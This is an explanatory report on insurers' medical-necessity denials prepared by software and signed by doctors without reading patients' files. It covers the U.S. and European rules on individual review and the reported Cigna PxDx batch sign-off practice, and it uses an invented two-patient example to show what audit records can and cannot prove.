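# Procedural Compliance Without Individual Case Review in Automated Decision Workflows

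## What an individual review is, and how a record can exist without one

Many rules require a qualified person to decide certain matters case by case. In American health insurance, for example, a doctor usually has to look at a patient's situation before the insurer denies coverage on medical grounds. Software now prepares many of these decisions and a person signs them. The record can then have a valid signature, an acceptable reason and a date within the deadline even though nobody assessed the case.

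In an *individual case review*, a qualified person considers the facts of one case and could decide it differently because of them. *Procedural compliance* means meeting the formal requirements of a review, such as a credential, a signature, a deadline and a stated reason. In a *sign-off*, a person adopts a decision as their own, whether or not they assessed the case.

Much of the evidence comes from health insurers, which have adopted AI quickly. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 survey of large insurers in which 37% reported using AI to decide requests for approval before care and 44% to decide claims. They warn of a "toothless human-in-the-loop", a medical professional who reviews every denial, as the law often requires, but not thoroughly enough to stop incorrect denials. They also note that there is little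 hard evidence on how much insurers use these tools or how well the tools work.

### The path of a request for payment

*Utilization review* is an insurer's check of whether care is medically necessary and therefore covered. The wording of the *medical necessity* standard varies between plans and laws. Blue Shield Promise's *Appropriate Professionals, UM Review and Support* (2022), the policy of a Californian plan for people on low incomes, defines medically necessary care as care that is necessary and appropriate for a member's illness or injury by professionally recognized standards. Insurers need doctors to apply this definition because it leaves room for judgment.

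Utilization review can happen before, during or after care. In *prior authorization*, the patient's doctor asks before treatment, and the insurer either agrees in advance to pay or declines. Concurrent review happens during treatment, such as when a hospital wants to keep a patient longer. After care, the insurer reviews the claim (a request for payment) that the doctor or hospital sends. A refused prior authorization can prevent treatment, whereas a refused claim leaves somebody with a bill. *Proposed Standards Updates to 2025 Accreditation Programs* (2023), a draft from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits health plans, gives insurers 72 hours to answer an urgent request before care, 15 days for a non-urgent one in a commercial plan, and 30 days for a request after care.

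Whenever the review takes place, the request starts with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis, and sometimes medical records. Salesforce's *Authorization Request Process Flow in a Payer's Office*, documentation for software that insurers use, describes a typical order for prior authorization. An intake worker enters the request. An administrative reviewer confirms that the patient is a member, the necessary documents are included and the doctor is in the insurer's network. A nurse then compares the request with clinical guidelines and either approves it or marks it for a doctor to review.

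Software can do much of the early sorting. Insurers, including UnitedHealth and Cigna, say AI never denies care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter agrees that this is technically true but says the software selects which requests go to a clinician. Sutter represents the other side of the dispute, since she works for a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, but her account is compatible with the insurers' statement.

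Many refusals at this stage involve no medical question, because the claim is a duplicate or the plan explicitly excludes the service. Blue Shield Promise, for example, does not send explicit exclusions to a physician, since nothing about the patient could change the answer. In KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), which covers plans on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov, lack of medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons insurers reported for denying in-network claims, compared with 25% for administrative reasons. That 5% is still about four million of some 79 million reported reasons. These proportions are rough, because another 36% of the reasons were reported as "other", which could include anything, and the data exclude refused prior authorizations.

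If a request raises a medical question and the nurse cannot approve it, it goes to a *medical director*, a doctor whom the insurer employs or contracts to decide medical necessity. In second-level cases at Kaiser Permanente, the reviewer may also consult the referring doctor, according to its *Prior authorization and utilization review*. Software may approve a request as medically necessary, but only an appropriate clinical professional may deny one, according to NCQA's *FAQ Directory* (2025). Regulators told ProPublica, an investigative news organization, that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use their expertise.

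The insurer then sends a decision letter. A patient who disagrees can file an *internal appeal*, asking the insurer to reconsider. Blue Shield Promise assigns appeals to someone who took no part in the original decision, does not work under the person who made it, and has experience treating the condition. If the insurer upholds the denial, the patient may have a right to *external review*, in which an independent reviewer outside the company decides.

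ProPublica followed one claim through all of these later steps. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency in the fall of 2021. Cigna, which managed his employer's plan, refused to pay. Its letter carried a medical director's signature and said the test was not medically necessary. He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although doctors need a test to establish one. Seven months after the blood draw, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

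### What the record contains and what a review consists of

To document that an appropriate professional reviewed a denial, Blue Shield Promise accepts a handwritten signature or initials, an electronic signature or identifier, or a signed note in which a staff member attributes the decision to the professional. Under the last option, the doctor need not leave any mark in the file. Network Medical Review's *Appropriate Professionals for Delegated UM Cases* (2020) also accepts a signature or initials as enough to demonstrate professional review. These rules only determine what counts as proof. Neither policy allows a doctor to skip the assessment, and Blue Shield Promise's states that a physician or other licensed professional "reviews and issues" each medical denial.

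Each item in the file is evidence of something fairly narrow. The credential describes the reviewer. Altura MSO's *Denial Review and Notification* (2025), another insurance-side policy, provides for a roster listing each reviewer's specialty, board certification and training. A signature is evidence that the reviewer adopted the decision, and a timestamp is evidence of when. The reason code puts the denial in a category, and the letter records what the insurer told the patient. An insurer can produce all of these without opening the medical records.

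A written rationale is better evidence that someone reviewed the case, because it is harder to write one without reading the patient's file. TRICARE (2019), the health plan for the American military, requires each review to include a complete statement of the evidence and the reasons for the decision, along with the reviewer's signature, printed name, specialty and credentials. But software can now write such statements without much difficulty, and Mello and colleagues report that insurers' AI tools already generate recommendations and correspondence about individual requests.

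An individual review consists of events, most of which leave no document. The reviewer must have access to the relevant facts, which they lack if the records never arrived or a summary left out the decisive page. Someone must consider those facts. The facts must also be able to change the result, so that the same reviewer could have reached a different decision with a different file. This last condition is the hardest to see from outside, because a case file contains only the decision the reviewer made, not what they would have done if the patient's history had been different.

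### One invented case in two workflows

Suppose an insurer covers a scan of the lower back only after six weeks of physical therapy. Ana's doctor requests a scan, but she has had only three weeks of therapy, and nothing in her notes would justify an exception.

In the first version, Dr. Lin, a medical director, opens the notes, reads about the three weeks of therapy, looks for warning signs that might justify an early scan, finds none, and denies the request at 10:14. In the second version, software searches the insurer's payment data, finds fewer than six weeks of therapy bills, and drafts a denial, which Dr. Lin signs at 10:14 without opening the notes. Both times the file contains Dr. Lin's name and license number, an electronic signature, the time 10:14, a reason code for incomplete therapy, and the same template letter, sent well within the deadline.

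A doctor requests the same scan for another patient, Ben. Ben has had eight weeks of therapy, but he paid for it himself, so the insurer received no bills and the therapy appears only in his doctor's notes. If Dr. Lin reads the notes, Ben gets his scan. If Dr. Lin signs the software's draft without reading them, Ben gets a denial that states a false reason, and his file looks exactly like Ana's apart from his name and case number.

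An auditor who checks only that the required documents are present will pass Ana's denial with a reading, Ana's denial without one, and Ben's denial. The auditor cannot tell them apart because both ways of working produce those documents. A larger sample does not help, because the additional files contain the same kinds of documents. Stricter formal requirements, such as a second signature or a shorter deadline, do not help either if a reviewer can meet them without the notes.

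Real audits have gone somewhat further than this. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) audits the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans. Its audit protocol *Part C Organization Determinations, Appeals, and Grievances (ODAG)*, approved through May 2024, contains 22 timeliness tests. It also requires auditors to select at least 30 denied requests, check each file to confirm that a physician or other suitable professional reviewed the decision, and separately check the file for clinical accuracy. For decisions made before care, the insurer must submit a table with 25 columns, mostly identifiers, dates and times. The table has no column for the reviewer's name, the records they opened or the minutes they spent.

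The accuracy check is an improvement, because an auditor who reads Ben's notes will find the therapy. But it will not reveal that Ana's request was denied without review, because that denial was correct. An accuracy check tests the decision directly and the review only indirectly. The more often the software is right, the fewer errors an auditor will find to suggest that nobody is reading.

Ana lost nothing, as an insurer might point out. But the insurer cannot tell her from Ben by looking at the payment data, and the rule that a doctor must review each denial exists for patients like Ben.

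### Three situations that are easy to confuse

Public argument about "AI denials" tends to run together three different things: a fully automated decision, a sign-off without assessment, and a bad assessment.

In a fully automated decision, software decides and no person takes part. This can be proper. NCQA allows it for approvals, and ProPublica notes that Medicare and Medicaid automatically stop payment on wrongly coded claims, though not on medical grounds. The record can also show that a decision was automated. CMS's *Elimination of Routine Reviews Including Documentation Compliance Reviews* (2017) tells Medicare's contractors to distinguish "automated review" from review of the medical records and from review without them, and CMS's *Chapter 3 Revisions (Segment 1) in Publication (Pub.) 100-08 Program Integrity Manual* (2024) keeps a table of review types in the manual. Labels like these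 at least let a reader of the file learn that nobody read the medical records.

A sign-off without assessment puts a qualified person's name on a decision they did not examine. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company's doctors denied claims such as van Terheyden's this way, through a system called PxDx. Cigna called that description incorrect. The patient may get the same result as under full automation, but the record is worse evidence because it suggests an assessment that did not take place. The sign-off also lets an insurer say truthfully that a doctor made every denial.

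In a bad assessment, the reviewer considers the facts and gets the answer wrong. Van Terheyden's internal appeal looks like an example. The second letter cited the absence of an earlier deficiency in his records, which suggests that somebody had consulted them and drawn a poor conclusion, although a letter cannot prove this, for the reasons above. Better training or clearer criteria might help a doctor who reasons badly from a file, but will do little if the doctor never opens it.

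Whether a denial was correct is therefore weak evidence of whether a review took place. It can also be unclear what counts as a review. A doctor who spends forty seconds on a summary has considered something, and a simple case may need no more than that. Whether this amounts to an individual case review depends on whether the summary contained the facts that mattered and whether the doctor would have acted on them.

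Assessment can drop out of a workflow at several points. A doctor may be able to sign a decision without opening the file, or sign many at once (a *batch sign-off*). Staff targets can leave reviewers who do read the file little freedom to depart from the software's recommendation. If software chooses which requests reach a doctor and what the doctor sees of them, it can shape the outcome before the review begins. Even with the whole file on the screen, a reviewer's attention can fail because of time pressure or *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

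## What the law requires a reviewer to do

Whether Dr. Lin broke a rule by signing Ana's denial unread depends on what kind of plan Ana has and where she lives. In the United States, one federal regulation governs denials under employer plans, others govern denials under Medicare Advantage, and each state regulates the insurance sold within its borders. European law addresses the problem through data protection and, more recently, rules for AI.

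Legislators have mostly been precise about who must act. They have written less about what evidence a reviewer must consider, and very little about what would prove that the reviewer considered it.

### Employer plans

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private employers' benefit plans. Its claims regulation, *§ 2560.503-1 Claims procedure* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets very different rules for first denials and appeals.

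For a first denial, the regulation does not require a doctor to be involved. The plan must have safeguards to ensure that its decisions follow the plan documents and treat similar patients alike. It must also send a letter with the specific reasons for the denial and the plan provisions behind them. If the plan considers the care medically unnecessary, it must explain to the patient the clinical judgment as it applies to that patient's circumstances. The letter can either include this explanation or promise to supply it free of charge on request, and the wording does not require anyone to have written it before the letter goes out.

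The review on appeal must be much more thorough. The reviewer must be someone who did not make the first decision and does not work under the person who did. The reviewer must decide again without deferring to the denial and must consider everything the patient submits. If the denial involved a medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a health professional who is trained in the relevant field and whom the plan did not consult the first time. The plan must also provide for identifying the medical experts whose advice it obtained. This process comes close to an individual case review, but it happens only when a patient appeals.

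When a plan denies disability benefits, the regulation requires its letter to explain why the plan disagrees with the health professionals who treated the claimant. Like the written statements that TRICARE requires, such a letter is better evidence of a review than a list of reasons. The regulation does not require this explanation for ordinary medical denials.

A patient whose plan doesn't follow these procedures may go to court without finishing the plan's appeals. Plan documents can also require more than the regulation does, such as a decision by a medical director. In 2025, a federal judge in California let part of the *Kisting-Leung* lawsuit against Cigna proceed, partly because of such a requirement.

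### Medicare Advantage

Under 42 CFR 422.566, a Medicare Advantage insurer that expects to deny a request as medically unnecessary must first have a physician or another suitable health professional review the decision. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted license and sufficient expertise, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. A companion rule, 42 CFR 422.101, requires the insurer to base the decision on evidence including the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes.

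These two rules leave a gap. The insurer, as an organization, must base its decision on the notes, and the professional must review that decision. An insurer could therefore argue that it met both rules if its software took account of the notes and its doctor reviewed the result without opening the notes. The argument is not strong, since a reviewer required to have medical expertise is presumably meant to use it, but neither provision explicitly excludes this reading.

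CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo to insurers, says they may use an algorithm to assist with coverage decisions. They may not use one that decides from a larger data set instead of the individual patient's history, doctor's recommendations or notes. In CMS's example, software may predict how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital, but the insurer cannot stop paying merely because the predicted day has arrived. It must first re-assess her condition and find that she no longer needs that level of care. An algorithm alone also cannot justify refusing a hospital admission.

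The memo states what an insurer must consider but does not make clear how anyone could verify that it did. CMS did not specify who must re-assess the nursing-facility patient or what record they must keep. If the patient uses the fast appeal for such cases, the insurer must give a specific, detailed explanation and bears the burden of proving that ending coverage was correct. That burden does not include proving that someone assessed her beforehand.

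Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, now has a similar arrangement. Since January 2026, a pilot program called WISeR has had technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain services in six states. Mondaq (2026), a publisher of law-firm articles, reports CMS's assurance that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the program's safeguards and performance, alleging that the agency failed to answer its earlier request. Until such records are public, people outside the program can't check CMS's assurance.

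### State laws of 2024 to 2026

California's Senate Bill 1120 comes closest to explicitly requiring individual case review. It amended section 1367.01 of the state's Health and Safety Code, and AGORA's archive of AI legislation reproduces the text in *California SB 1120* (2024). Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history as applicable, and the individual circumstances. Because the same sentence specifies who must decide and what they must review, an insurer cannot easily have software review the case and a doctor merely sign the decision.

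The statute also bars the software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Software that contributes to the review must draw on the patient's own clinical information and not solely on data about groups. Regulators may inspect the software.

In California, a denial letter must give the clinical reasons and describe the criteria. A written denial to the treating doctor must also name the professional responsible and include a direct telephone number or extension. Ben's doctor could therefore call Dr. Lin and ask what she made of the eight weeks of therapy in his notes. This is an easy and fairly good way to check whether she read them, but it depends on someone making the call. The regulator also examines compliance during periodic visits and can impose a penalty for each failure. But the section does not require the insurer to record which documents the reviewer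 opened.

Arizona's House Bill 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" before the insurer denies a claim as medically unnecessary, according to the text from the Arizona Legislature. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". Arizona already required the medical director who made such a denial to sign it, according to a summary of the signed bill from the Arizona Legislature (2025). The new duty also applies to prior authorization, and the law took effect on July 1, 2026, according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives.

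The Arizona House of Representatives' summary of an earlier version of the bill includes a ban on insurers using AI to deny care for any reason involving medical judgment. Its summary of the signed bill lists no such ban. *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026), by the Arizona Medical Association, the doctors' group behind the bill, nevertheless presents it as a law that stops insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. That is a fair description of its likely effect. The enacted wording is broader in one respect, because "any other source" includes a nurse's recommendation as well as a program's. It is weaker than California's in another, because it does not list what the medical director must read. It would be odd for a director who had not read Ben's notes to claim independent medical judgment about him, but the statute leaves that inference to a court.

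According to Mondaq, Maryland's HB 820 and Nebraska's LB 77 prohibit insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care based solely on the output of AI or an automated algorithm. Indiana's HB 1271, from March 2026, covers *downcoding*, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Insurers may not use an automated process to downcode claims on grounds of medical necessity unless a human reviews the member's medical record. Unlike Arizona's law, Indiana's specifies which document the reviewer must read.

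Federal politicians have tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a proposed moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for legislation to override many of them. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute, and Arizona's law took effect as planned in July 2026. Arizona's law may also be hard to challenge as AI regulation, because its duty applies whether or not an insurer uses software.

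An older federal limit on state law probably matters more to patients. The ERISA claims regulation generally leaves state insurance law in place, but ERISA itself bars states from applying that law to plans in which the employer pays claims from its own money, even if an insurance company administers them. Most American workers with coverage through their job are in such plans. The federal regulation still applies to them, but it does not require a doctor to review a claim before the plan first denies it.

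### European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation, but under the first two the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that lawyers widely read the article as requiring a human in the decision chain.

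European data protection authorities said in joint guidelines of 2018 that one person's click is not enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated, because the right would then be worth little. In their view, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An appeal court in Amsterdam took a similar view in 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. The guidelines are persuasive, but these requirements appear in them and not in the article itself.

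In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court in the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

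The Court considered how much the outcome depended on the machine, not just who formally made the decision. The same reasoning might apply to an insurer whose doctors sign nearly everything its software proposes. But this would extend the judgment, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies and the Court was not asked what an insurer's own doctor must do before signing. The doctors may also agree with the software often because it is usually right.

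Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics). The Act does not list what a person must do for their involvement to be meaningful, but ministers may make regulations on this. The Act also loosened the general restriction on automated decisions, while keeping stricter rules for sensitive information, including health data.

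Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Related articles require the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and require the system to log events automatically. The EU has postponed all these duties until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing health insurance and deciding who qualifies for public healthcare, but it does not mention a private insurer's decisions on claims.

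### A link in the decision and an overseer of it

The European texts show that lawmakers can want two different things from a human. Baum and Laux argue that phrases such as "human in the loop" obscure the difference, and they propose distinguishing the two by cause and effect.

In their terms, a person is *in the loop*, like a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is *on the loop*, like a switch, if the system produces decisions by default but the person can step in to prevent or change them. For example, a doctor is a gate if software can deny a claim only after the doctor approves the denial, and a switch if the software denies the claim unless the doctor objects within an hour. By this definition, a compulsory sign-off is always a gate, however routine it becomes.

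Baum and Laux argue that an overseer must be systematically prepared for the task and able to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any of them is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. They conclude that well-organized oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the formal human presence that the wording of Article 22 seems to require.

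One person can hold both roles, but they warn that this creates conflicts. A reviewer who has to act before the process can continue is part of the operation under review, and may lose the distance needed to judge it. Where nobody else is available, they suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions.

The distinction is useful, though it fits the statutes less neatly than Baum and Laux suggest. Article 14 itself makes human confirmation a necessary link in one case. When police or others use AI to identify people remotely from biometric data, it generally forbids them to act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers evidently thought such a link could also be a safeguard if the people involved actually checked something.

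Oversight also cannot replace individual review in health insurance, because the two catch different errors. An overseer who studied the software might discover that payment data omit therapy that patients pay for themselves, and could fix the problem for everyone in Ben's position. Dr. Lin, who sees one case at a time, might never notice the pattern. But until someone finds the flaw, Ben can get his scan only if a person reads his notes.

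Neither role by itself amounts to an individual case review. Dr. Lin is a gate if no denial can go out without her signature, whether or not she reads the notes.

### Which rules a bare signature could satisfy

The table gives the answers for the rules with the clearest requirements. The last column covers only what the provisions themselves require, and regulators may ask for more.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must consider | What proof the rule requires |
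|---|---|---|---|
| Employer plans, first denial (29 CFR 2560.503-1) | The plan; no clinician necessary | Plan documents; no list of medical evidence | A letter with specific reasons; the clinical explanation may follow on request |
| Employer plans, appeal (same regulation) | A new decision-maker, who consults a suitable health professional on medical questions | Everything the patient submits, without deference to the denial | A letter with reasons; a way to identify the experts consulted |
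| Medicare Advantage (42 CFR 422.101 and 422.566) | A licensed physician or other suitable professional, before the denial goes out | The insurer must use the medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes | No record of what the reviewer read |
| California (Health and Safety Code 1367.01) | A licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issues | The treating doctor's recommendation, clinical history and individual circumstances | A letter with clinical reasons; for the treating doctor, the reviewer's name and direct number |
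| Arizona (HB 2175 and existing law) | The medical director | The individual denial, with independent medical judgment; no list of records | For prior authorization, a signed denial with an explanation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person, unless an exception applies | No list in the article | No specific record |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A person with meaningful involvement | No list in the Act | No specific record |
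| EU AI Act, Article 14 and related duties | A competent, trained overseer with authority | The system's operation, limits and output | Automatic logs of the system's operation |

Suppose Dr. Lin signs the software's draft without opening Ana's notes. If Ana's employer funds her plan, the federal regulation gives her little to complain about, since it doesn't require a doctor's involvement at this stage. The insurer would still have to give her a clinical explanation if she asked for one, and her plan documents might promise that a doctor will make the decision.

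A ban on decisions based "solely" on automation may protect people less than it seems to. Read literally, it doesn't apply once a person signs the decision, because a human then took part. The European authorities' guidelines and the British wording both rule out this reading in principle. State laws that use the same word may also rule it out through other duties, but the word alone does not.

The Medicare Advantage rules fall in between. An insurer that relied on Dr. Lin's signature would have a named professional and a date, and could argue that its software considered the notes for her. If the software used only payment data, as in Ana's case, that argument fails under CMS's guidance because neither Dr. Lin nor the software considered the notes.

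In California, signing Ana's denial without reading it breaks the law even though the denial was correct, because the statute prescribes how the professional must reach the decision. It also breaks the law in Arizona, because Dr. Lin relied solely on the software's recommendation. Signing fifty denials with one click would be even harder to reconcile with a duty to review each one individually.

But a stricter duty does not by itself change what is in the file, so it does not help a patient, regulator or judge find out whether Dr. Lin met it.

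### Proving that the decider considered the case

American courts faced this problem long before decisions were automated. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture issued an order setting maximum rates for the agencies that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies sued, alleging that he had issued the order without hearing or reading the evidence or considering their arguments, and had relied on what his staff told him.

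In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that a decision by an official who had not considered the evidence would not be the hearing that the law required. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, in a sentence lawyers still quote, "The one who decides must hear." The official had to consider and appraise the evidence that justified the decision, but did not have to sit through every day of testimony. Assistants could take the evidence, sift it and analyze it. By that standard, a medical director could work from a nurse's good summary but could not simply adopt the nurse's conclusion.

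The dispute returned to the Supreme Court several times. The agencies' lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture under oath about how he reached his decision, including how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court ruled that they should never have done so. Justice Frankfurter compared the Secretary to a judge, who may not be questioned about how he reached a judgment.

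Under the two rulings, officials must consider the evidence personally, but a challenger usually cannot question them about whether they did. Courts normally presume that officials have done their duty. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed questioning in some circumstances. If an official made formal findings, a challenger must first make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior. If there are no such findings, testimony may be the only way to learn how the official decided. An agency that records formal findings is therefore better protected from questioning than one that does not, whether or not anybody read the evidence.

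There are decent reasons for the 1941 rule. Without it, anyone who lost a case could question the official who decided it, and senior officials would spend much of their time defending old decisions. People's later accounts of their own reasoning are also not especially reliable. But under the rule, the formal record often has to serve as proof that the official considered the case, even though it cannot show this.

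The doctrine covers public officials, such as those who decide benefits or immigration cases, but not a private insurer's medical director. Patients who sue can try to question that doctor under oath and demand the insurer's internal records, subject to the ordinary rules on evidence. In suits over employer plans, though, judges often consider only the file the plan had when it decided, which may contain little beyond the reason code, the signature and the letter. Even if a judge allows questions, the doctor will answer them years after the denial. A doctor who has signed thousands of denials is unlikely to remember Ana's, and can only testify about what they usually did.

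## Batch sign-off of denials produced by a matching rule

The best-documented example of doctors allegedly signing denials without reading the file involves PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), the Cigna system that rejected Nick van Terheyden's claim for a vitamin D test. PxDx needs only a list that pairs each test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary.

When a doctor bills an insurer, the claim carries a code for the procedure and at least one for the diagnosis. A computer checks whether the diagnosis is one that Cigna accepts for that procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the computer queues the claim for denial. A medical director signs the denial, and Cigna sends the patient a letter saying that the procedure was not medically necessary. Former employees told ProPublica that directors signed the queued denials in batches. One former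 Cigna doctor said that it took about ten seconds to submit fifty.

Cigna accepts most of this description but says its directors review each claim before they approve a denial.

Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who advised insurers on cutting costs, helped develop PxDx after Cigna recruited him in 2010. He told ProPublica that his team had already built something similar at UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealthcare did not directly say whether it uses such a system. Former executives said an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to question them.

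According to an internal presentation from 2014, Cigna was then paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nerves, which control functions such as heart rate and sweating, without looking at patients' files. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it. For some of these claims, PxDx therefore replaced automatic payment, rather than careful review, with denial. Cigna may have had good medical reasons to stop paying for some of the tests. But the law in many states requires a doctor for a denial and not for an approval, so Cigna now needed a medical director's signature to deny claims it had been paying without one.

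### What the codes left out of van Terheyden's case

Van Terheyden's doctor ordered the test because of persistent bone pain. Without enough vitamin D, the body draws calcium out of the bones, and an untreated deficiency can lead to osteoporosis. The pain could affect a comparison of two codes only if someone had recorded it under a diagnosis code on the list of accepted codes.

ProPublica does not report which diagnosis code his claim carried. A different code might have gotten it paid, in which case the problem lay partly in the billing. Either way, the list produced the same result for his claim as for one from a patient with no symptoms whose doctor had used the same code.

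The test had already confirmed van Terheyden's deficiency when Cigna's first denial arrived in early 2022. The Cigna doctor who upheld the denial on appeal cited van Terheyden's records, so access to the records was not enough to correct the mistake. A reviewer at MCMC, an independent medical review company, later called the test "medically necessary and appropriate", and that decision led Cigna to pay. The reviewer noted that the test had confirmed the diagnosis and that van Terheyden risked fractures without supplements.

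His case shows that Cigna used the list to reject at least one claim it should have paid. Cases like his can't be used to estimate how often this happened, because few patients take a $350 bill to an outside reviewer.

### What the journalists found

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, another news organization, published their joint investigation in March 2023. They relied on an internal spreadsheet, other corporate documents and interviews with former Cigna staff, most of whom spoke anonymously. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment through PxDx in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

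The spreadsheet was a monthly scorecard of the cases each medical director had handled. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter had 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. One colleague had more than 80,000, and another had more than 63,000. If the company-wide total covers the same two months, these three signed most of the denials.

The interviews vary in value. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, called PxDx "a system built to deny claims", but he did not help develop it and now runs a company that helps doctors in disputes with insurers. Muney is a better witness because he helped create the system and still defends it. He told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials, and that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require Cigna to hire many more medical directors. Another former official, who helped conceive the program, said he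 and his colleagues thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone". They asked Cigna's lawyers, who approved it.

The column of large numbers in the documents is headed only "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors said the numbers were total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them. It is unclear how many claims PxDx approved in the same period, so nobody outside the company can calculate the proportion it refused. The counts also don't show how many denials were wrong.

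The average of 1.2 seconds per claim needs particular caution because the published account does not explain how Cigna measured the time, or whether it included any reading a director did before opening the batch. A director could also study one claim for a minute and submit the next hundred together, and an average would not show the difference. The former doctor's estimate of ten seconds for fifty claims is 0.2 seconds each, a sixth of the average in the documents. Both figures could be correct if some batches took longer per claim than others.

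A counter on ProPublica's web page adds to the uncertainty. It estimated how many claims Cigna's doctors could have denied while the visitor was reading. A copy of the page published by the North Dakota Legislature (2025) shows 6,618 claims after 91 minutes and 55 seconds. That is 1.2 claims per second, whereas 1.2 seconds per claim would have given about 4,600. The counter may contain a programming mistake, but the discrepancy is a reason to want the underlying data. The number of denials per doctor is firmer evidence, and a capacity test can use it instead of the disputed average.

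The Maryland Insurance Administration had not investigated the system, but it told ProPublica that the system, as the reporter described it, raised "some red flags". Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate a case, and the agency said this would be difficult for a director who merely approved the software's output.

### Cigna's defense

Cigna first argues that PxDx exists to pay claims faster. In a press release, Cigna (2023) called it a simple process that had helped speed up payments to physicians, and said it covered a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Howrigon objected that Cigna had been paying these claims before PxDx. Cigna's decision to add the nerve test to the list supports him, because it expected to refuse claims it was already paying. But automatic payment may still have been faster for other services on the list.

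Cigna also says that its doctors do review the claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which it filed with the patients suing it, the company says that directors looked at what the patient's doctor had billed, the diagnosis code, Cigna's policy on the service and some other basic details from the claim. A director who agreed that the service was unnecessary could then sign the denial. Cigna says its coverage policies, which rest on peer-reviewed research and clinical guidelines, made this review efficient. It calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate and says evidence in the case will show this, but it offers no other figure in the report.

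This account is compatible with much of what former employees said. Cigna does not claim in it that directors opened patients' medical records. Cigna and the former employees disagree about whether the directors considered the few facts on the claim itself.

Cigna points out that PxDx operates only after treatment. AIS Health's *News Briefs* quotes the company's statement that patients "are not denied care through this review in any way". That is true of the test or treatment on the bill, but a patient who has had to pay for one test may hesitate before having another. Van Terheyden did receive a bill. Cigna says its contracts mostly prohibit in-network doctors from charging patients for the unpaid amount. If so, the doctor bears the loss in those cases, and patients who go outside the network are more likely to be charged.

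The company adds that its letters name the coverage policy and explain how to appeal. It also says its directors can and would reverse a denial if they received evidence that the service was necessary. It describes PxDx as standard in the industry. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, Cigna compares it with processes that the government's Medicare agency has used for many years. The comparison is imperfect because Medicare's automatic system does not reject claims on medical grounds.

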